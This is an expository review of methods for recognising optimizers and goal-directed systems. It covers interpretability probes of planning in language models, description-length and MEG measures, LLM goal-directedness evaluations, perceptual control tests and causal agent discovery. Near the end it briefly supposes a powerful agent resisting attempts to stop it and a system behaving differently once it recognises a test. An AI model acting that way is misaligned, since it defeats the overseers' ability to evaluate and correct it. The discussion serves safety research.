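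Couplets also show how far probes and interventions can differ in their results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the completions took the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models relied on the rhyme word in the first line throughout. The Gemma result rests on only five pairs of prompts, but judging by the probes alone, all three models would have seemed to be planning at the line break.

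*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied tasks with several correct paths and measured how much information a model's activations shared with a correct path it didn't take. In a short path-finding task, a model trained on next-token prediction shared 7.6 times as much information with that path as with an irrelevant one. In a longer task, it shared 1.45 times as much. This suggests that the model has more than one option available, but the paths can be worked out from the prompt, so the information needn't come from a search. In a stricter experiment of his own, Sion changed which unchosen path continued while keeping the choice and certain internal representations the same. In the main condition, his decoder was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He doesn't conclude that the model lacked representations of the unchosen paths, since a different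 probe might have found them.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can work through without writing any of them down. The model is given a graph with several equally long branches and has to name the first point on the branch that leads to a given target. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to handle three steps when trained only on final answers. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 handled seven with only examples in its prompt. These are the largest numbers of steps at which the models still did detectably better than guessing. Models trained to write out the steps solved problems with twenty, the most tested.

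The ceiling seems to come more from what training discovers than from what networks can represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers, and proves that training with suitable worked examples can achieve this. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also had eight layers, and its attention suggested that it traced the path backward from the target. Following a single path backward takes several steps but involves no comparison of options, so a model could pass this test without meeting the internal-search definition.

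### Before and after training on a task

A language model trained only to predict text is hard to classify under these definitions. Training reduced its prediction errors, but the frozen model doesn't reduce them further. Its fluent text is extremely improbable compared with random strings of letters, so it scores very highly on the surprise-based definition if the metric is how natural the text sounds. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, which forms a loop, but it receives no signal about how good the text is. It also has no single target to which it returns, because a different prompt can lead it to write something entirely different. A prompt for a couplet may still give it a target for one line, as the rabbit example shows.

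Hanna and Ameisen suggest why such planning might be rare. During ordinary text training, the model receives the correct previous words even where it would have written the wrong ones, so failing to prepare for later words doesn't make its later predictions worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for text it has written itself, might encourage more planning.

Better results after such training don't show that an agent has learned to search. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. Before this training, the models chose a best move in at most 8 percent of positions, even with help on the answer format, and afterward they did so in 27 to 76 percent. But the internal features that became prominent mainly represented information already visible in the prompt, such as how far the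 game had progressed. The models gave matching moves for rotated or reflected versions of a board only about 57 percent of the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training improved the use of visible information but didn't produce strategic reasoning. The surprise-based score clearly rose without any sign of search, although the models were small and the method could have missed it.

An agent loop can add search to a model without changing the model. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model, without further training, to propose rules for managing a processor's cache (a small store of quickly accessible data). A simulator scores each rule, and a memory of earlier attempts guides the next proposals. The system reduced one measure of cache misses from 58.2 to 54.1 under one reward and raised the coverage of certain delays from 61 to 74 percent under another.

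This is selection in Demski's sense, because the system scores candidates and then chooses one. The whole system meets the internal-search definition because it explicitly includes the reward function, whatever happens inside the language model. It also meets the feedback-based definition, since each score changes what the system tries next. Flint's definition fits less well, because the result depended on where the search began. A run without a good starting rule leveled off at a hit rate of 42.7 percent, well below the runs that had one, and a run that began with an established rule called Hawkeye ended slightly below that rule's baseline.

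## Can an optimizer be recognized by watching it?

Probes and interventions require access to a system's internals. An observer who has only a record of what the system did can still ask whether the record is easier to explain if the system has a goal. Yudkowsky turns this question into a test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose one person sends another a message describing a series of events, and the message starts by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is. If that statement shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length, the hypothesis of an optimizer has predictive value.

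For example, suppose a mouse makes 50 left-or-right turns in a series of mazes. Describing them without a hypothesis takes 50 bits. An observer who thinks the mouse wants the cheese might predict each turn toward it with 90 percent confidence. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe an event of probability p, so each turn toward the cheese takes 0.15 bits and each turn away takes 3.32. If the mouse turns toward the cheese 45 times, the total is about 23.5 bits. The hypothesis saves 26.5 bits, and it passes if stating that there is a mind, what it wants and how reliable it is takes fewer bits than that.

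This is stricter than a penalty for complicated metrics, because the observer must also count the length of the claims that an optimizer exists and that it has a certain power. The hypothesis must also be shorter than any mechanical description, the condition that ruled out the bottle cap. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads and always succeeds" is much shorter than a list of 100 flips, but "it always lands heads" is shorter still. If the mouse's turns had alternated between left and right, a rule about alternation would likewise have been a better explanation than a desire for cheese.

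### When ten bits count against an optimizer

Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this resembles a common mistake with p-values. The score comes from a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good without an optimizer. The strength of evidence depends instead on a likelihood ratio, the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. If every possible optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

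The commenter thought the measure might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, the score would overstate the evidence. If an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring between 10 and 11. The probability of getting such a score by chance alone is 1 in 2,048. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20, not the 1,024 that 10 bits would suggest. An observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an optimizer should now put them at about 49 to 1.

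The message test avoids this objection because the message has to include how powerful the optimizer is. Someone who claims that it always achieves at least 100 bits has no code for a 10-bit outcome. The test is a Bayesian comparison in another form, because the difference in length between two descriptions of the same events is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis corresponds to its prior probability.

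### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes such a comparison. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical makeup and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the paper, a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is described by the function it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because its switching rule and its goal take about equally long to state. A fixed policy can count as an agent. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, even without its search, is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its rule, which is a huge list of weights.

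If the observer starts with even odds, then

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed actions across all the agents under consideration, with each agent weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. D is the same average for devices.

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle can follow any rule that determines its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and what is in front, and over 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The table shows their results converted to bits, so each entry is the length of a description of the moves.

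| What the triangle did | Described as a device | Described as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Changed its target partway | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds. The odds favor an agent by about 940 to 1 for the direct route and by nearly 100,000 to 1 for the clumsy one. So even an inefficient agent can be recognized, provided its target is hard enough to reach by accident.

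The random walk shows a weakness of the formula. With four possible moves, guessing takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits for the whole walk. Both hypotheses need more bits than guessing, yet the formula gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because the formula allows only two answers. Both hypotheses would fail Yudkowsky's requirement that a hypothesis shorten the message.

The classification also depends on which agents the observer considers. The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that switch goals. Without those agents, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the triangle is classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the only goals in the experiment were the balloons. A system can therefore look like a device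 because the observer didn't consider its goal.

One could instead treat every rule that a computer can follow as a possible device, giving shorter programs more weight. But one such program contains a general planner, which can imitate any agent once someone adds a goal. The planner adds only a fixed length to the program, and this limits how strongly the evidence can favor the agent hypothesis, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for the time they take. Devices would then be penalized for planning while agents were not, and everything might look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The line between agents and devices therefore depends partly on how the observer penalizes computation.

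### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal hypothesis with chance instead of with a mechanical rule. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), treats a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it optimizes that function.

A utility function alone doesn't say how competent the system is. For each achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that action. If β is zero, the choice is random. The higher β is, the more often the policy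 chooses the best action, and a negative β favors bad ones. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the actual policy, π:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers all the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what happens when the system follows π. When there is a series of decisions, the model's choice at each one also takes later decisions into account.

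Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and it predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit.

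MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if someone adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero. This avoids the problem with arbitrary units that affected some measures of optimization power. A random policy scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the utility. The maximum score is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the scores of such policies a negative sign if one wants to distinguish them from successful ones.

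Under another theorem, if a system's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system must appear at least as goal-directed toward the earlier variable as toward the later one, provided the observer allows for every utility function over each. The forester's aim of growing oaks for visitors two hundred years from now should already show in the state of the forest next year, if the observer records every feature through which her work affects the later forest.

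The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a goal, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward the cliff. For the real reward, a policy that moved at random 10 percent of the time scored 2.4, compared with 0.95 at 30 percent and 0.20 at 50 percent. The researchers also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, as an observer who didn't know the goal might. Those scores were higher, at 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9, but also fell as random moves increased.

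In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal and measured a policy that was optimal for each size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The paper describes the score for the real reward as decreasing, though it rises slightly at four squares. The last column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the real reward does. (The search isn't guaranteed to find the best function, which may be why the last column is lower in the first row.)

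The measure does not compare goal-based explanations with mechanical ones, so it would give the maximum score to a coin that always lands heads if the observer treated each landing as a decision and heads as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore look for goals among the effects of the actions, and note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little.

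### Tests of language models

A low score can reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. In one task, the model measures some blocks with a noisy instrument and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. To estimate R*, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers 17 and the model's towers 16.5, the model scores 0.75.

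They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. None of the models clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

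The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a different goal effectively.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids it could see in full. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

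A useless key did change the model's behavior. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. An observer who didn't know the instructions might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

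They also used a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the failures came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is limited because some mistakes could match a wrong map by luck, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the reconstructed map overall, and simple changes to the relevant activations did not reliably change its behavior.

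### What watching can miss

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since they call their probability subjective. The methods can still be useful for detection, because two observers who agree on the possible goals, the rival rules and their prior odds should reach the same answer from the same record.

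Choosing which goals to consider is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. If all three goals lead to the same moves, an observer can't tell from the record which one the mouse has. The goal that fits best can also be wrong. In the grid with four goal squares, the policy was optimal for all four, but the best-fitting utility function rewarded only the nearest ones. An observer who relied on that function would wrongly expect the policy's designer not to care about the others.

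False beliefs can hide a goal. If a mouse wants cheese but believes the cheese is always on the left, it goes left every time, finds the cheese half the time and scores zero on MEG for wanting cheese. Goals are even harder to infer when other agents are present. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing to mislead a competitor. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its past behavior alone, even if the observer can assume that a model of the world guides the agent.

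Watching a system also provides little evidence that it is pursuing a goal if the goal would have come about anyway. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would do no better than one that wandered at random. MEG is zero for both, which MacDermott and colleagues would interpret as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the mouse has no goal.

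A less extreme case is a thermostat in a mild week, which scores very low on Yudkowsky's formula. MEG compares it with random switching, which would overheat the room, so leaving the heater off all week looks like good evidence of a goal of 20 degrees. But a heater with a broken switch would also stay off all week and get the same score. An observer would have to wait for a cold night or open a window to tell them apart.

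## Can an optimizer be recognized by disturbing it?

Opening a window in a room that is already at 20 degrees shows whether an idle thermostat works, because a working one soon turns the heater on. *The Engineering of Purpose* suggests a similar experiment with a toilet tank. The float valve does nothing while the tank is full, but pressing the flush lever lightly for a few seconds lets some water out. The float then sinks and opens the valve, and the tank refills.

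### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, developed a general version of this experiment. According to his theory, an organism acts to keep what it senses close to a reference value, as a thermostat does. His test for the controlled variable looks for the quantity that a system is holding steady:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
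2. Disturb that variable, and work out how far it would move if nothing resisted.
3. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If the two are about equal, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less than expected, something is resisting.
4. Block the system's perception of the variable, or its means of acting on it. If the system was responsible, the resistance should end.

On a night when the room would settle at 10 degrees without heating, the heater with a gain of 9 holds it at 19. Opening a window lowers the unheated temperature by 8 degrees. The room would fall to 11 if the heater's output stayed the same, but it falls only to 18.2. If the experimenter makes the sensor keep reading 19, the heater goes on adding 9 degrees and the room does fall to 11. Locking the heater's output has the same effect.

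A guess about what a system controls can pass with one disturbance and fail with another. Suppose the window is closed again and someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, which makes the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the air. The heater cuts back until the room is at 14.5 degrees and the sensor is at 19.5. The lamp doesn't heat the room, so if the heater hadn't responded, the room's temperature would have stayed the same and the sensor's would have risen by 5 degrees. Instead, the room cooled by 4.5 degrees and the sensor warmed by only half a degree. The better guess is therefore that the thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, which usually matches the room's.

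Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, tried this on people. Three cursors drifted left and right across a screen, each pushed by its own slow disturbance. Moving a handle shifted all three, one in the opposite direction to the others. The subject chose one cursor and used the handle to hold it still for about a minute. The computer recorded the handle's position, and Powers compared it with the cursors and the disturbances.

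When the subject holds one cursor still, the handle's movements cancel that cursor's disturbance but are unrelated to the disturbances of the other two. If the three disturbances are independent and equally strong, good control reduces the variance of the chosen cursor's position almost to zero and roughly doubles the variance of the others' positions. An experimenter who knows the disturbances can therefore identify the chosen cursor without asking the subject.

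Someone looking for the cause of the handle's movements would probably pick the disturbance, because its correlation with the handle was 0.995, while the chosen cursor's was typically about 0.1. But the subject could see only the cursor, not the disturbance. Good control removes most of the variation that would have shown what the subject was responding to. Powers thought this had misled generations of psychologists, who mistook disturbances for stimuli and didn't notice what people were controlling.

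### Guessing the variable

The test can reject a wrong guess but doesn't supply the right one. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two men at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one loop of a knotted rubber band. The man on the right moved his pen, and the man on the left, who had been told to keep the knot over a dot, moved his in the opposite direction. Both pens left lines on the board. The viewers had to guess what the man on the left had been told to do.

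None of the hundred or so viewers in the first study got it right. In a second study, only 26 of the 203 viewers who hadn't seen the demonstration before did. Many thought the man was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In a third study, Willett and colleagues told some viewers to watch the knot and others to watch his pen. Five of 40 in the first group answered correctly, compared with four of 39 in the second. The viewers could see the disturbance, the response and the knot, but most didn't think of the knot's position as something to control.

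Two different guesses about what someone is controlling can also fit the same verbal description. If a person keeps the "size" of a rectangle constant while someone else changes its width, the person might be controlling either its area or its perimeter. When a square with sides of 4 centimeters is widened to 6 centimeters, its height must become about 2.7 centimeters to keep the area constant, but 2 centimeters to keep the perimeter constant. Disturbances can similarly help answer Rajcic and Søgaard's question of whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. An experimenter could swap the piece for another, or feed the mouse something else first.

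### Resistance without control

A room with thick stone walls may cool by only half a degree in the hour after someone opens a window. An experimenter who expected it to cool like a wooden cabin would conclude that something was resisting the change. The fourth step of the test can expose this passive stability, because there is no sensor to cover, and switching off a heater makes no difference if it wasn't running. Similarly, a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom without relying on any perception that the experimenter could block.

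The heater with the outdoor sensor is a harder case. It keeps the room's temperature steady when the weather turns colder, and covering the sensor ends this resistance, so it passes all four steps if the experimenter changes only the weather and doesn't check what the sensor measures. Opening a window reveals the mistake, because the room then cools by the full 8 degrees. The experimenter needs to disturb the variable in several ways, including some that the system can detect only by sensing the variable itself.

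### Persistence and plasticity

Biologists have measured recovery without first deciding what counts as control. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two properties. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path toward a goal after a deviation. For example, a homing torpedo may follow the noise of passing whales for a while, then turn back toward its target. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from many starting points. Flint's definition uses similar ideas, with perturbations in place of deviations and the basin of attraction in place of the starting points.

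Both properties come from the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. In 1950, Sommerhoff argued that a goal-directed system must modify its behavior in relation to its target. Nagel included both properties in his account but also required the system to have several parts that respond to and correct for one another's changes. He meant this condition to exclude the marble. For Nagel and Sommerhoff, a system was plastic if it could reach its goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea point out that on a line or a flat surface without boundaries, even something wandering at random will eventually reach any goal, so they ask how long it takes to get there.

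Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and random movement scores zero on average. Plasticity is 1/S, where S is how much the path lengthens, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1.

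The researchers applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming along a channel toward a higher concentration of an attractive chemical, and to a person searching for a hidden heat source. The person moved one finger along a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate, starting from the center each time, and the researchers moved the heat source between the 40 runs.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | Between 0.08 and 0.48 within 12 grid units of the source |
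| Extra path per unit of starting distance | 1.40 or 1.99, depending on the finish line | 5.67 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 or 0.50 | 0.18 |

A persistence of 0.04 means that about 52 percent of the bacteria's moves were toward the chemical. The person did much better close to the source. Between one and two grid units away, 65 percent of the moves were toward it, compared with 38 percent by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. On average, the person began to feel the heat about four units away, and persistence was significantly higher within that distance.

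Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and fairly high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. But the tasks were so different that Lee and McShea don't conclude that people are more persistent than bacteria, and this difference weakens their conclusion about independence too. The bacteria's plasticity score also came only from those that reached the finish line, whereas their persistence score included many that didn't. A thought experiment in the paper is more convincing. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step, has high persistence but low plasticity.

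Neither experiment involved a deliberate disturbance. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction, so its own movements provide the deviations. Lee and McShea treat persistence as a bias toward the goal from wherever the system is, so an observer can measure it just by watching. But the observer has to know where the goal is. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup would go straight to the bottom from any side and score 1 on both measures, better than the bacteria or the person. Lee and McShea say that their measures can't identify a goal-directed system, only compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

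### Changing what actions do

Opening a window changes the state of a room but not how the heater's actions affect it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effects of a system's actions instead. By its definition, a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

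The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, and choosing left gets it 30 percent of the time. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way 75 percent of the time.

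The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new conditions in place over many trials and waits for the mouse's behavior to settle. Moving the cheese once, without the mouse's knowledge, would show nothing about how it chooses. The test can work even with a single left-or-right choice. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions has trouble with such a choice, because it takes only one bit to describe and a goal can't shorten that description much.

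Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by breaking the connections between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should also stop responding to changes in where the cheese is, because its choice would make no difference. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Without these assumptions, the procedure can find agents that aren't there. It can also merge two agents with the same goal, such as a robot and the person it is helping.

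The point at which an agent changes its choice can reveal facts about its environment as well as its goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best action switches. Suppose the mouse usually finds the cheese on the left, and the experimenter starts putting it on the right in a fraction m of trials, leaving the rest as before. If an optimal mouse switches to the right when m reaches 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its choices alone that the cheese was on the right 20 percent of the time before, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

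### The thermostat and its maker

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The existing thermostat still switches the device on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent, although it easily passes Powers's test. But if its designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have wired the switch the other way around, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent by the same definition.

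The two verdicts are useful for different predictions. Considering the thermostat alone helps predict what will happen tonight if a repairman installs the wrong device. Predicting what next year's model will do requires including the designers, who will hear about the problem. A bottle cap fails the causal test too, but a manufacturer that starts making wider bottles will also make wider caps. This fits Filan's view that the real optimizer was whoever designed the cap.

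The same reasoning applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues say that such a policy is "in general" not an agent once training ends, because it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do, but that the policy and its training process together are an agent. Thewording "in general" allows for exceptions. A network with working memory might detect that its left and right controls had been swapped and compensate without any change to its parameters, so it would pass the test by itself.

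Including the creation process can change whether a system is judged safe. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, it will reflect how people's opinions respond to recommendations. If people began to respond differently, the model would change, and so would the policy trained on it. By the causal test, the system could then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

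A 2026 experiment by Arghal and colleagues is a rough version of the test. They removed a locked door from a grid but left its key, which changed what picking up the key would achieve, and the language model usually stopped collecting it. This suggests that the key was mostly a means of reaching the goal. But the language model could see the whole grid, so it may have followed one fixed rule that covers grids with and without doors. Whether it changed its policy depends on whether the observer treats the door as part of the state or as part of how actions work. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on such choices. For instance, if an observer leaves the cheese out of a model of the mouse, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

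### When a disturbance misleads

A disturbance can be too strong for the system to counteract. Suppose the heater with a gain of 9 can add at most 12 degrees. If the experimenter lowers the unheated temperature by 30 degrees, from 10 to −20, the room's temperature falls by 27 degrees, from 19 to −8. An experimenter could easily put the 3-degree difference down to measurement error. Very small disturbances are also uninformative if the variable normally fluctuates by as much. An experimenter therefore needs to try a range of sizes before concluding that nothing is resisting the disturbance.

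Success with familiar disturbances doesn't show that a system will handle new ones. The agent that learned in mazes with red doors would pass any test that moved it around those mazes. These results would support the guess that it was heading for doors, but a test with a blue door would not. A fixed policy can fail or turn out to have a different goal outside the conditions it was made for, so a test covers only the kinds of disturbance the experimenter tried.

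Some systems can be safely disturbed only in part, or not at all. A doctor can give a patient a sugary drink and measure how quickly the patient's blood sugar returns to normal, but completing the test by blocking the patient's insulin would be dangerous. With a powerful agent, the most informative disturbance might be an attempt to stop it, but by the time we found out that it resists, it could be too late. Kenton and colleagues suggest software simulations as a setting where experiments are easy to run. This helps only if the system behaves in the simulation as it would outside, which a system that can recognize a test might not do.

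An observer can also wait for disturbances to happen on their own. A cold night, for example, tests a heater without anyone opening a window. But the observer then has to estimate how far the temperature would have fallen without the heater, and can't switch it off to check. That estimate is a baseline, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as a baseline in the surprise-based definition.
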